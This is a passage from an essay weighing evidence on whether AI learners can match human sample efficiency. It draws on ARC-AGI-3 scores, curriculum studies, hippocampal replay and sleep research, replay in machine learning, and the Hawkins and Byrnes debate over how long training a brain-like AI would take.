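Some of this failure came from the way the tests handled memory, because a learner that forgets the results of its experiments gains little by choosing them well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes two changes for its model GPT-5.6 Sol. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed old material to make room for new. OpenAI says the model then finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official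 leaderboard.

By September the best score had risen to 62.7 per cent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports this score for the Foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness lets the model carry forward notes of its choice. If the model had finished every level with the same efficiency, it would have used about 26 per cent more actions than the human standard, but it may equally have matched people on most games and failed on others. With a second harness, the Provider Adapter, it scored 99.9 per cent, according to EconoTimes (2026). *AI #197*, a newsletter by thezvi, describes a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the latest leading model.

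These results count against the idea that a learner needs a childhood to explore well. GPT-6 Astra never had a body or years of play, yet it learned how unfamiliar games worked in close to the number of moves a person needs. But it had already learned from an enormous amount of text and later training, so its efficiency in a new game is weak evidence of how much data it took to become that good. The score also excludes any reasoning between moves. The 62.7 per cent result cost $26,000, or about $470 a game, for puzzles that people usually solve in minutes. The model may be nearly as sample-efficient as a person in these games but use far more computation.

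The games may also have been partly familiar to the AI systems. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier set of puzzles, the model used the correct colour code without being given it. The Foundation concluded that the model's training had included a lot of material from those puzzles. A company could also generate thousands of games resembling ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them. The Foundation reduces this problem by keeping its test games private and making them different from the public ones, but it can't inspect a company's training data.

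### Whether the order of experience matters

A learner can get experience in a helpful order without choosing it. Linda Smith and colleagues (2018) argue that infants' own growth arranges what they see. A young baby's view is full of faces, mostly those of the same few people at close range. Towards the first birthday, hands and the objects they hold become more common. A few objects, such as those at mealtimes, appear again and again, and their names are among the first nouns children learn. The baby therefore gets a lot of practice with a few things before meeting many others.

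Medical evidence shows that the timing of experience can matter. Richard Le Grand and colleagues (2001) tested people born with cataracts that were removed when they were two to six months old. After at least nine years of sight, they were still worse than others at telling apart faces that differed only in the spacing of the features. But this may reflect how the brain develops more than the best order for data, since a computer program has no comparable period in which unused connections are lost.

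Researchers can test the effect of order separately by training neural networks. Saber Sheybani and colleagues (2023) trained networks on head-camera videos from infants of different ages. The networks learned most when the youngest infants' videos came first, apparently because those scenes were simpler and changed more slowly. Other researchers have imitated babies' poor eyesight by starting with blurred pictures and gradually sharpening them. Hojin Jang and Frank Tong (2021) confirmed an earlier finding that this helps networks to recognise blurred faces later, but found no such lasting benefit for objects. Both results concern vision, and neither suggests a data saving close to a thousandfold.

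The best-known claim that starting with easy material helps language learning comes from Jeffrey Elman (1993). He trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an invented language. Some had clauses inside other clauses, such as "boys who chase the dog see girls", where the network must remember "boys" to predict "see" instead of "sees". The network failed when it was given the full mixture of simple and complex sentences from the start, but succeeded when it was given simple sentences first and more complex ones in stages. It also succeeded on the full mixture if Elman limited its memory to a few words at first and then extended it. He suggested that children's limited memory might help them in the same way.

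Douglas Rohde and David Plaut (1999) could not confirm this. Their networks learned at least as well from the full mixture as from the staged version, and the staged version did worse as they made the invented language more like English. When they restricted which nouns and verbs went together by meaning, so that dogs often chased cats but seldom read books, the networks had extra clues to which noun belonged with which verb. This made it easier to learn directly from complex sentences. Rohde and Plaut suspected that Elman's network had failed on the full mixture because its initial connections were too weak. The staged curriculum may therefore have helped only because the network was badly configured.

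Entrants in the BabyLM contest, which has run every year since 2023, have tried curricula on a much larger scale. Ordering the text was one of the most popular ideas in the first contest, which drew about 30 entries. Entrants sorted sentences by length, word rarity or difficulty for a model. The organisers concluded that these attempts were largely unsuccessful, though a few brought modest improvements. The winners instead used a better network design. In 2024 the best entry combined two ways of predicting missing words, and the organisers found that scores rose strongly with the computation used in training. That supports Knoche's expectation that learning more from less data will usually require more computation.

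Defenders of ordered experience reply that a sorted text file is a poor imitation of childhood. A short sentence of common words, such as "It is what it is", can still be hard for a baby, who can't connect it with anything in view. Parents adjust their speech to what a particular child understands, and the scenes that go with the words change as the child grows. A fixed curriculum also can't be changed to revisit something a learner has misunderstood. One reader of Knoche's essay similarly argues that people can look for the information they lack and get corrections for their own mistakes, whereas a language model in the first stage of ordinary training takes whatever text comes next.

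The reply is fair, so the BabyLM results are stronger evidence against sorting text than against ordering experience to suit the learner. But the reply also weakens the case that order is a separate cause of efficient learning. If a curriculum works only when it responds to what the learner already knows, much of its benefit comes from active learning and good teaching. In 2025, BabyLM's organisers added a category in which a model could learn from a teacher's responses to sentences the model had produced. The teacher could be another language model, though, trained on far more text than any child hears.

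## What replay and sleep add

Even a learner that chooses well meets most events only once. It can learn more from an event by storing it and going over it later, which researchers call replay. Brains replay experience during rest and sleep, and machines can replay it from a memory buffer. If brains replayed each day's experience many times, replay could explain much of the data gap.

### Why a brain might need two kinds of memory

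A patient known as HM could hardly remember anything new after surgeons removed large parts of his hippocampus, a structure deep inside the brain. He also lost his memories of the weeks and months before the operation, but his older memories seemed intact. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) cites such cases as evidence that a memory depends on the hippocampus at first and on the cortex later. This shift is part of consolidation, the process by which new memories become stable and join older knowledge.

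Perhaps the brain makes two copies at once, and the one in the hippocampus simply fades sooner. But rats and monkeys that lost the hippocampus some time after learning remembered more than those that lost it almost immediately, although more time had passed since they learned. The copy outside the hippocampus must have become stronger in the meantime. McClelland and colleagues propose that this happens as follows:

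1. An event produces a pattern of activity across the cortex. The hippocampus quickly stores a compressed version by making large changes to the connections between its own cells.
2. Later, a reminder or the brain's own activity during rest or sleep revives part of the stored pattern. The hippocampus fills in the remainder.
3. Signals from the hippocampus then recreate something like the original pattern in the cortex, which changes its own connections slightly each time.
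4. After many repetitions, mixed with other experiences, the cortex can produce the pattern without help.

The researchers used a small neural network to show why the cortex should learn slowly. The network had already learned facts about eight plants and animals, such as that canaries can fly. The researchers then taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly. When they trained it repeatedly on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but began to classify all animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that can't fly. The network needed more presentations of the penguin when these were mixed with the old examples, but it retained nearly everything it had learned before.

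If the cortex works like this network, it isn't very sample-efficient, because it needs many presentations of each new fact, which the hippocampus supplies by replaying a single event. This would support the experience view, since a fairly ordinary learning rule could then look efficient to an outside observer. It would also make part of the brain's advantage easy to copy, because a computer can do the hippocampus's first job by saving a file.

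### Replay in rats and people

Rats have "place cells" in the hippocampus, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular place. Wilson and McNaughton (1994), in *Reactivation of hippocampal ensemble memories during sleep*, recorded 192 hippocampal cells in three rats while the animals slept, looked for food, and slept again. Cells that had fired in the same part of the box or maze fired together more during the second sleep than during the first, but cells that had fired in different places did not.

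The effect was strongest during ripples, which are short bursts of rapid, synchronized activity in the hippocampus, and it lost nearly two-thirds of its strength about every 12 minutes. Replay probably matters for learning. Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues (2009) used brief electrical pulses to interrupt ripples while rats rested after training, and these rats learned a maze more slowly than rats that received the same pulses between ripples.

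Place cells can also repeat a route in order, much faster than the rat ran it. *A hidden Markov model for decoding and the analysis of replay* cites experiments in which replay was 20 times faster than the original run in the hippocampus and five to ten times faster in the cortex. However, *Hippocampal replay of experience at real-world speeds* reports that many replay events move no faster than a real rat, and that earlier work had found the 20-fold speed in only a minority of ripples. *Temporally structured replay of awake hippocampal ensemble activity* (Louie and Wilson, 2001) found that during REM sleep, the stage in which people dream most vividly, rats replayed stretches of tens of seconds to minutes at about their original speed.

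Researchers can usually record single cells in people only when patients already need electrodes for medical reasons. Niediek, Reber and colleagues recorded 1,415 neurons and small groups of neurons in 17 people with epilepsy (*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 2026). Some of these cells responded to one person or thing, whether the patient saw a picture or read the name. In the evening, each patient learned a short story that linked several of these people and things. During deep sleep, the cells that responded to the people and things in the story fired together more than comparable cells did, especially during ripples.

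But the cells didn't fire in the order of the story. In the hippocampus, only 11 of the 28 pairs of cells with a clear firing order matched it, no better than chance. The human hippocampus may therefore strengthen links between the contents of a memory without replaying the events in order. The motor cortex, which controls movement, may work differently. *Learned Motor Patterns Are Replayed in Human Motor Cortex during Sleep* reports that a sequence of activity used to control a computer cursor reappeared there in its original order.

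Most human studies instead measure brain activity from outside the head, for example through the weak magnetic fields it produces. In a common method, described in *Temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM) measures replay in both animals and humans* (Liu, Dolan and colleagues, 2021), researchers first train a program to recognise the activity that each picture evokes. They then check whether these patterns follow one another in the learned order, with a regular delay, while the person rests. *Impaired neural replay of inferred relationships in schizophrenia* used this method and found less replay at rest in people with schizophrenia than in people without it.

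Kern, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state*, give reasons to doubt that the method is sensitive enough. They found no replay in recordings from 21 people who had learned how ten pictures were connected and then rested for eight minutes. To see whether they could have missed it, they inserted artificial replay into recordings made before the learning began. The method detected it only when it occurred about 80 times a minute, whereas electrodes inside the brain record 1.5 to 4 ripples a minute in resting people.

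Earlier simulations made the method look far more sensitive, partly because their artificial brain activity was too clean. Dolan, who helped develop the method, is one of Kern's co-authors. Their result doesn't prove earlier findings wrong, because replay may come in bursts, and replay in the cortex may not depend on ripples. But these studies don't yet give a reliable estimate of how much people replay.

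### How much a night's sleep helps

If replay greatly increases what people learn from each day, sleep should greatly improve their memory of it. Lea Berres and Edgar Erdfelder (2021) combined over 800 results from studies that compared memory after sleep with memory after the same amount of time awake. People remembered more after sleep, by an average of 0.44 standard deviations, so a typical person who had slept would outperform 67 per cent of those who had stayed awake. Berres and Erdfelder also found signs that positive results were more likely to be published, so the true benefit is probably smaller.

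Some of the benefit of sleep may not come from replay. A sleeping person takes in little that could interfere with what she has just learned, and a rested person is better at learning the next thing. Chloe Newbury and colleagues (2021) found that losing sleep before learning reduced memory by 0.62 standard deviations, and losing it afterwards by 0.28. If sleep helped memory mainly through replay, we would expect losing it after learning to do more damage.

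More direct evidence comes from experiments that try to trigger replay. A person might learn where a picture of a cat belongs on a screen while hearing a meow, which the experimenter plays again quietly during sleep. Xiaoqing Hu and colleagues (2020) combined 91 experiments of this general kind and found that memory improved by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. This is good evidence that reactivating a memory during sleep strengthens it, but the improvement is again modest.

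People who get more of a particular stage of sleep don't reliably remember more, either. Sandra Ackermann and colleagues (2015) tested 929 young adults' memory for pictures and recorded their sleep at home. They found no significant relationship between any stage of sleep and how well people retained the pictures, although many smaller studies had reported one. This suggests that an extra half-hour of deep sleep makes little difference to this kind of memory. It doesn't show that sleep is useless, because almost everyone in the study slept.

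The evidence on physical skills is weaker still. People often tap out a learned sequence of keys faster after a night's sleep than the evening before. Steven Pan and Timothy Rickard (2015) analysed 34 articles on such tasks and found no evidence that sleep itself improved the skill once they allowed for tiredness at the end of practice and other complications. Sleep might still protect a skill from being lost.

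Naps may matter more to babies, who have more to learn and sleep more. Sabine Seehagen and colleagues (2015) showed babies aged six and 12 months some simple actions with a hand puppet. Only those who napped for at least half an hour within the next four hours remembered the actions. In an experiment by Rebecca Gómez and colleagues (2006), 15-month-olds heard a made-up language in which the first word of each sentence predicted the last. Babies who stayed awake afterwards recognised particular sentences, while those who napped seemed to have learned the more general pattern.

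Learning a general pattern can reduce the data a baby needs, because she doesn't have to hear every sentence that follows it. But these studies involved small groups and brief lessons, and none measured how much extra teaching would have made up for a missed nap. If sleep doubled what a child kept from each day, a far larger benefit than the adult studies suggest, she would need about half as much experience. That would account for a factor of two in a gap of tens or hundreds of thousands.

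Comparing one night with one day could underestimate what replay does over a lifetime, since a brain that never mixed old experience with new might gradually lose what it knew. Some evidence comes from three young people, studied by Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues (1997), whose hippocampus was damaged at birth, at four and at nine. All three were very poor at remembering daily events, but they had attended ordinary schools and acquired language, literacy and general knowledge within the low average to average range. Part of each hippocampus remained and may still have supported some replay, but normal hippocampal function doesn't seem necessary for learning a language from a human amount of speech.

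### How much experience fits into a night

Nobody has measured the total amount of experience that a person replays in a night, but multiplying four quantities gives a rough estimate:

experience replayed = replay events per second × length of each event × speed-up × time asleep

*Sleep spindles mediate hippocampal-neocortical coupling during long-duration ripples* reports that 14 patients with epilepsy slept for an average of 428 minutes. About 83 per cent of that, or 356 minutes, was non-REM sleep, when ripples are most common. The ripples Wilson and McNaughton recorded lasted 74 milliseconds on average. The other figures come from counts of ripples and from the studies of replay speed, which found replay at up to 20 times the speed of the original experience.

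Ripple counts vary widely. The 14 patients had 3,748 detected ripples in total, about 268 each for the night. Kern and colleagues cite human rates of one to 15 a minute during non-REM sleep. *Sleep loss diminishes hippocampal reactivation and replay* reports that rats had 0.57 ripples a second early in natural sleep, falling to 0.46. The review *Active Dendrites and Local Field Potentials* gives a range of 0.5 to 3 ripples a second, each lasting about 50 to 150 milliseconds.

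| Assumed rate | Ripples in a night | Experience replayed at 20 times life speed | At life speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 14 patients | 268 | 7 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Highest human rate, 15 a minute | 5,300 | 2.2 hours | 7 minutes |
| Rats early in sleep, 0.57 a second | 12,200 | 5 hours | 15 minutes |
| Highest rate and longest ripples in the review | 64,000 | 53 hours | 2.7 hours |

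The first three rows assume that each ripple lasts 74 milliseconds. All four assume that every ripple replays the past day, which is generous. Wilson and McNaughton's effect faded so quickly that, at the rat rate, replay of a particular experience might total only about ten minutes. But the counts may also miss ripples, because electrodes reach only a small part of the hippocampus. Replay while awake would add at most 1.7 hours, even if a person had four ripples a minute all day, and replay during REM sleep, at the speed of the original experience, would add at most 1.2 hours.

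A person who sleeps for 428 minutes is awake for almost 17 hours. At the rate of replay found in rats, a night of sleep increases the day's experience by about 30 per cent. That would lower the ratio between *Motif 3*'s tokens and a typical 12-year-old's words from 125,000 to about 96,000. Even if the brain replayed experience at 20 times life speed during every second of sleep, it would replay 143 hours of experience a night, and the ratio would still be about 13,000. The brain could replay more than that only if it replays faster than these studies have found, or replays several experiences at once.

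Replay could be more valuable than these totals suggest if the brain selects what is worth learning. If only 1 per cent of a day, or ten minutes, matters, five hours of replay could repeat those minutes 30 times. The highest human rate would allow 13 repetitions, and the 14 patients' average rate wouldn't allow even one. Some human studies cited by Kern and colleagues suggest that the brain does favour certain memories, including weakly learned ones.

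### Replay and imagination in machines

Machines can replay far more of their experience than this. In 2015 DeepMind introduced DQN, the predecessor of the DDQN program that Tsividis compared with people. DQN learned Atari games while keeping its million most recent moments of play in a memory buffer. It learned from random samples of this buffer, using each moment about eight times on average. Dharshan Kumaran, a neuroscientist at DeepMind, told R&D World that the theory of complementary learning systems had inspired the buffer, which also keeps one run of similar experience from dominating what the program learns.

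In a shorter test on the game *Breakout*, DQN scored 317 points with its replay buffer and 10 without it. Even with replay, it needed about 38 days of play on each game, far more than a person needs. Tom Schaul and colleagues (2016) then had DQN replay surprising moments more often. The new version did better on 41 of 49 games and learned about twice as fast. Doubling the speed helps, but it gives little reason to assume that choosing what to replay could make a few hours of replay as useful as thousands.

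A program with a world model can also learn from actions it only simulates. Knoche's example is EfficientZero V2, introduced in 2024, which uses its world model to test possible moves before choosing one and reanalyses old play as the model improves. After the equivalent of two hours of Atari play, its average score across 26 games was 2.43, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human reference player scores 1.

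A few very high scores raise that average. The median was 1.29, and the program beat the human player on only 15 of the 26 games. It did badly on some games that require long exploration before any reward. Imagination can't help much if the program has never found anything that earns points. In *Private Eye*, a detective game, it scored about 100 points, while the human player scored nearly 70,000.

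Learning from less play in this way requires a lot of computation. The first EfficientZero took about seven hours on four graphics cards to learn from two hours of play, and it went over each moment hundreds of times. Knoche expects a machine that keeps learning from few real events to have the same drawback, because it would need to update its world model, imagine outcomes, plan and replay after each event.

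Dreamer 4, a program from 2025, learned to find diamonds in *Minecraft*, which takes a long series of steps, without practising in the real game. Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained its world model on 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, and Dreamer 4 then practised entirely inside that model. It was the first program to find diamonds after learning only from recordings, and it did better than earlier systems trained on 100 times as much data. In a separate test, the researchers included the players' key presses and mouse movements for only 100 of the hours, and the world model still gained most of its ability to predict the effects of actions.

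But it found a diamond in only 0.7 per cent of hour-long attempts, and 2,500 hours is about five months of waking life. So the result is better evidence that imagination can replace live play than that it can match a person's sample efficiency. Imagination wasn't especially fast either. One high-end graphics card could generate about 20 frames a second, roughly the speed of the game itself, although a company can save calendar time by running a world model on many cards at once, as it can with an ordinary simulator.

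### Reading the same text again

Developers of language models can replay text simply by training on it more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models to see how quickly repetition loses its value. They found that reading a text once and then repeating it r times is worth about as much as reading this many times as much new text:

value = 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−r/15.4))

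Four passes through a text are worth as much as one pass through 3.7 times as much text, so the first few repetitions are almost as good as new text. Later passes add less, and even unlimited repetition is worth only 16.4 times as much as a single pass. Each pass takes as much computation as reading the same amount of new text. If a brain benefited from repetition in the same way, replaying ten important minutes 30 times would make them worth about 14 times as much as experiencing them once.

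Better training methods can raise the limit of 16.4. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) trained models to fill in missing words instead of always predicting the next one. Each pass hid different words, so the models faced new problems in the same text, and repeated text remained almost as useful as new text for about 100 passes. These models needed more computation than ordinary models before they outperformed them.

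Konwoo Kim and colleagues (2025) trained language models on only 200 million tokens of text, close to the number of words a 20-year-old from a talkative home has heard, but set no limit on computation. They repeated the text, used larger models, did more to keep the models from memorizing it, and combined the predictions of several models. They estimated that, with enough computation, this would match the standard method trained on about five times as much text. A model trained this way would still know far less than one trained on trillions of tokens.

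A language model can learn more from rewritten versions of a text than from exact repeats. The developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 (2025) compared the two methods using encyclopedia articles. The model answered 23.8 per cent of factual questions correctly after ten passes over the original articles, and 28.9 per cent after one pass over ten rewritten versions. It read about the same amount of text in both cases, but another model had to do the rewriting.

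Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a method from Yang and colleagues, goes further than rewriting by generating new documents on related themes. According to Knoche, it helps because ordinary training teaches a model how the words within a document are related but not how two documents can express the same idea. The method beat simple repetition for models trained on up to a trillion tokens. Unlike much artificial training text, its documents don't depend on a stronger model's knowledge, although a separate model helps find the pairs of similar documents to learn from. The search and additional training require computation beyond that needed to generate the documents.

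All these methods present old material again, mixed with other material and sometimes in a new form, which resembles what replay does for the cortex according to the complementary learning theory. Their measured savings range from about fourfold to nearly a hundredfold. Nobody has shown that the savings multiply when developers combine the methods, and even a hundredfold saving would leave most of the gap between the number of words people learn from and the number of tokens models train on.

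### Whether imagined practice counts

Byrnes thinks replay and imagination are largely irrelevant to comparing people with machines. In his example, only 100 of AlphaZero's 40 million games involve the outside world, but he would still count the 40 million as an important fact about how the program learns. He accepts that replay is valuable to an engineer who has plenty of computing power but little data. But a person replaying a memory or playing chess in her head isn't paying attention to her surroundings, so he argues that replay replaces new experience instead of adding to it.

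This is partly a disagreement about what to count. Sample efficiency measures how much experience a learner needs from the outside world, and by that measure EfficientZero V2 needs only two hours of play. Byrnes counts practice of any kind, including imagined games, which is closer to measuring compute efficiency. His measure matters for a sudden jump because a machine that has to imagine millions of games needs the computers and time to do it.

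His point about attention applies better to daydreaming than to sleep. Replay at night displaces almost no new experience, because a sleeping person would take in very little anyway. Daytime ripples are also so short that four a minute would take up only about five minutes of a 17-hour day, although a person may be inattentive for longer than each ripple lasts.

But the estimate for a night's replay supports his larger claim. If imagined practice counts for machines, it should count for people too, and at the rate seen in rats it adds only 30 per cent to a person's total. The first EfficientZero went over its experience hundreds of times. Human replay therefore can't do the same job on the same scale, and counting all practice widens the gap between people and such programs.

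One reader of Knoche's essay suggested that people might run mental simulations mostly unconsciously and orders of magnitude faster than real life. Byrnes replied that he didn't find this plausible, but didn't explain why in detail. Recordings from rats give his doubt some support. At the rate measured in rats, ripples fill only about 4 per cent of sleep. Even when replay runs at 20 times life speed, the brain therefore replays only about 0.84 seconds of experience in an average second of sleep, slightly less than it would gain from a second awake.

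The same reader pointed out that people can plan in large steps. Someone deciding how to get to Paris may think "take the train" in one second, although the journey lasts three hours. That thought is 10,800 times faster than the journey, and the ripple count doesn't rule this out. But the thought leaves out nearly everything that happens on the way, and it is useful only because the person already knows what trains do. Any data it saves would come from having a good world model rather than from many hours of replay, which is close to Byrnes's own view of why people learn efficiently.

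## The argument that learning in real time would slow a brain-like AI, and the reply

A newly built brain-like AI would know nothing about trains, so it couldn't plan a trip to Paris in a single thought. It would first need a world model, which takes a child years to build. Whether the AI would also need years depends on how much of its learning can happen faster than real time.

### Why fast chips might not help

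Jeff Hawkins, the neuroscientist whose theory of the cortex inspired Monty, argues in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) that fast chips alone would not give a machine a fast education. In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. Intelligence requires a model of the world, and a machine with the right learning algorithm still starts without one.
2. With few exceptions, a learner can build that model only by acting on the world and seeing what happens.
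3. The world runs at its own speed, however fast the learner thinks.
4. A machine would therefore need a long time to learn, often years, and could not suddenly come to know much more than people do.

Hawkins accepts that the machine could think quickly. A neuron needs at least five milliseconds to do anything useful, and he estimates that transistors are almost a million times faster. If learning sped up by the same factor, 20 years of experience would take ten and a half minutes. But he argues that such machines "cannot acquire new knowledge a million times faster". A robot building a habitat on Mars would take as long as a person to drill a hole in a piece of metal. A machine doing neuroscience would have to wait while somebody trained the rats. Learning to run a computer-chip factory takes years of practice, because books don't teach some of the subtle ways production can go wrong.

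Some of his other examples concern discoveries that nobody had yet made. Astronomers had to build a new type of telescope and collect data for several years before anyone knew about many of the planets around other stars. A machine built later can read the results, as a student does. The chip factory is better evidence that a machine would learn slowly, because the factory depends on skills that people find hard to write down.

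Hawkins accepts some exceptions to the third premise. He says a machine could learn some mathematics much faster than a person, and a program that explores the internet could learn as fast as it can follow links and open files. A machine might also learn to fly a helicopter in a simulator, which could in theory run faster than real flight, though he adds that this would still take time. In a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that people learn by moving through the world and handling things, but that an intelligent machine's body could be virtual. The argument therefore depends on how much of a machine's education these exceptions cover.

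Hawkins also argues against a millionfold speed-up, but a speed-up of about a hundredfold would be enough to fit 20 years of experience into ten weeks. The drill and the rats show why a millionfold speed-up is unrealistic, but not why a hundredfold one is. Hawkins expects machines to finish the work on Mars several times faster than people, though he gives no such figure for learning. If learning also sped up by, say, five times, a 20-year education would take four years.

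### Thirty subjective years of calculation

Byrnes replied to this kind of worry in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, also from 2021. He adopted something like Hawkins's view of the brain for the sake of argument, so the disagreement here is about how long a machine would take to learn.

Byrnes begins with an estimate by Ajeya Cotra, who had written a draft report on when AI might transform the world. One of her methods was to calculate how much computation a brain does while growing up:

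1. A report by Joe Carlsmith gives a median estimate of roughly 10^15 operations a second for the brain.
2. Thirty years, which Cotra takes as the time to reach adulthood, is about 10^9 seconds.
3. Multiplying these gives 10^24 operations, which would have cost about $10 million in 2019.

Cotra calls these 30 "subjective years". To estimate how quickly a machine could get through them, Byrnes uses AlphaStar, the *StarCraft II* program. He assumes its training took 10^23 operations over 14 days. If the 30 years took ten times as many operations, they would take 140 days on the same hardware, so the machine would get through about 80 subjective seconds in each real second.

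This result depends heavily on its inputs. AlphaStar's final version trained for 44 days, and if the 10^23 operations took that long, the 30 subjective years would take 440 days, or 25 subjective seconds per real second. Byrnes also thinks 30 years is far too many, since the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults and haven't spent every minute learning efficiently. Fifteen years at his original rate would take 70 days.

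A much larger uncertainty is how efficiently a computer could do the brain's job. Cotra multiplied the 10^24 by a factor centred on 1,000, partly because existing AI systems need more data than people do, and partly because human-made things tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. With that factor, AlphaStar's hardware would take about 380 years. She gave this method only 5 per cent of the weight in her forecast, partly because companies could already have afforded such a training run and had not produced a transformative AI.

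Byrnes answers that nobody can run an algorithm before someone finds it, and that a brain-like algorithm should need about as much data as a brain. He also argues that Carlsmith's figure already measures the work in computer operations, so adding a penalty for human engineering counts the same inefficiency twice. He expects the factor to be well below one. For example, if 30 neurons connected in a loop produce a regular rhythm, a programmer could replace them with a single line of code that calculates a sine wave.

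These replies are good if the machine is brain-like, which is the case in dispute. But Byrnes expects that low factor only after people have spent a few years making the software efficient, so the first long training run might be much slower. A company could compensate with more hardware. *Foom & Doom 1* cites an estimate that training GPT-4, probably mostly in 2022, took 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the computation in Cotra's 30 years.

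### Whether many chips can share one life

More hardware helps only if the chips can divide the work. AlphaStar's training was easy to divide because its learners could play many games at once. A single childhood may be harder to divide, because each experience changes how the learner responds to the next. The chips would then have to split the computation for each moment and exchange many messages to complete it.

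Byrnes considers a comparison that makes this seem a serious obstacle. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, estimated that signals pass between the brain's neurons 18 trillion to 640 trillion times a second. On a test of how fast a computer can pass messages around a network, the best supercomputer of 2014 reached about 24 trillion a second. If the comparison is fair, machines of that time could barely have simulated a brain at its normal speed, and training might take decades even if every lesson were a computer file.

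He thinks the comparison is unfair because the test sends messages between random points, so nearly all of them have to travel between chips. Most connections in the brain are short. If 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres wide, he estimates that only about one in a thousand messages would have to leave its chip. One of his inputs came out 17 times higher when he calculated it another way, but even with that figure, fewer than one in a hundred messages would have to travel between chips.

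Byrnes also offers a simpler argument. Chips are about ten million times faster than neurons, and billions of slow neurons carry out the brain's algorithm together, so it must be easy to divide. Even if engineers were 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing the work, they could still run the algorithm 100 times faster than the brain does. The 100,000 is an invented figure, and Byrnes says he is no expert on dividing computations. But he gives several reasons to think chips could run the algorithm well above human speed, and Hawkins agrees that they could.

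### Practice with a real robot

Byrnes raises an objection to his own argument, which is that training could be slow even on infinitely fast computers. This would happen if a machine could reach human ability only by controlling a real robot for "tens of thousands of hours of serial time", handling objects and talking with people, and if copies of the machine couldn't divide those hours among themselves.

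He doesn't convert the hours into years, but the conversion is simple:

| Hours of practice, one after another | Robot working day and night | Robot working 16 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 50,000 | 5.7 years | 8.6 years |
| 90,000 | 10.3 years | 15.4 years |

The last row is close to the 93,000 hours that a 16-year-old has been awake. A robot that never slept or broke down could accumulate that many hours in a little over ten years. Hawkins would then be right that the machine needed years, though it would need fewer than the teenager.

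Byrnes calls the case "highly unlikely". He expects programmers to train the AI on videos, books and virtual worlds, which a computer can go through quickly, and to add comparatively little real-world practice at the end. His evidence is that people who have spent their lives in the real world quickly learn to get around in a virtual one, so he thinks a machine trained in virtual worlds should be able to adapt to the real one.

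The analogy is weaker than it looks because designers make virtual worlds for people who already understand the real one. A virtual door opens as a visitor expects, but it may lack the friction, weight and sticking hinges that a robot must handle. A machine trained in the virtual world would not encounter these until the final stage of its training. How much this matters depends on how well skills learned in simulation carry over to real machines.

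Some evidence about people supports Byrnes. Children with spinal muscular atrophy can develop ordinary intelligence with little movement, which suggests that a general understanding of the world doesn't require tens of thousands of hours of handling things. But those children still had years of conversation at the speed of speech. A machine could read a transcript in an instant, but if it asked a person a question, it would have to wait for the answer.

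### Training in a couple of weeks

In 2021 Byrnes thought it plausible, meaning more than about 25 per cent likely, that time spent on training runs would delay transformative AI by less than five years. He is bolder in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), where he expects training from random connections to adult human ability to take "maybe a couple weeks".

Byrnes explains in a footnote that this assumes a speed-up of at least 100 times compared with people. The speed-up would come from faster calculation, parallel experience (copies of one learner having different experiences at once and pooling what they learn) and the removal of various human inefficiencies. He also assumes that researchers would have at least ten H100s, a powerful type of AI chip. He says training might take many months with a single gaming graphics card.

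The minimum speed-up he mentions, 100 times, is too small for his estimate. Fitting 20 subjective years into two weeks would require a speed-up of about 520 times. At 100 times, those 20 years would take 73 days.

His wording, "100+-fold", allows a speed-up of 520, and part of the difference could come from skipping what a machine doesn't need. A person who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for only 13.3 of those 20 years, so leaving out sleep reduces the required speed-up to about 350 times. A learner who needed only 15 years, a third of them asleep, would need about 260. Two weeks is therefore consistent with Byrnes's assumptions, but he doesn't say how much of the saving would come from speed and how much from skipping. At his stated minimum of 100-fold, 20 years of learning would take about ten weeks.

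Byrnes argues that developers would find the extra speed early, because nobody would start a year-long training run if a few months of work on the software could make it much faster. This is persuasive when the delay comes from slow computation, since programmers can rewrite slow code, but it doesn't apply when the AI has to wait a week for a customer to reply.

Byrnes and Hawkins also disagree about what the training has to produce. Hawkins rejects an explosion in which machines suddenly know much more than people. Byrnes has in mind a machine that can find out what it doesn't yet know. In his example, advanced AIs that had never heard of cryptocurrency would spend a day reading about it and experimenting with the code, which would be months or years of subjective time, and would then understand it better than any human expert. This example suits his argument because the whole subject is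 available as text and software. The same AIs could not learn in a day what goes wrong on a chip factory's new production line over a year.

### How much must happen in real time

Most of this disagreement comes down to one quantity. Let p be the share of a 20-year education that must happen in real time, one event after another, and suppose that the rest can run s times faster. The training time in years is then

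T = 20p + 20(1 − p)/s

Nobody can shorten the first term, but the second shrinks as computers get faster. Computer engineers use the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much adding processors can speed up a program when some of its steps have to run in order.

| Share in real time (p) | Rest 100 times faster | Rest 520 times faster | Rest a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
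| None | 10 weeks | 2 weeks | 10.5 minutes |
| 0.1 per cent | 11 weeks | 3 weeks | 1 week |
| 1 per cent | 5 months | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 10 per cent | 2.2 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 50 per cent | 10.1 years | 10.0 years | 10.0 years |

If p is the share of a machine's education that has to happen in real time, the machine can finish at most 1/p times faster than a person. At 1 per cent, the limit is 100 times faster. At 10 per cent, it is 10 times, so it hardly matters whether the computers run 100 times or a million times faster than life. If nothing has to happen in real time, the speed-up depends only on the speed of the computers.

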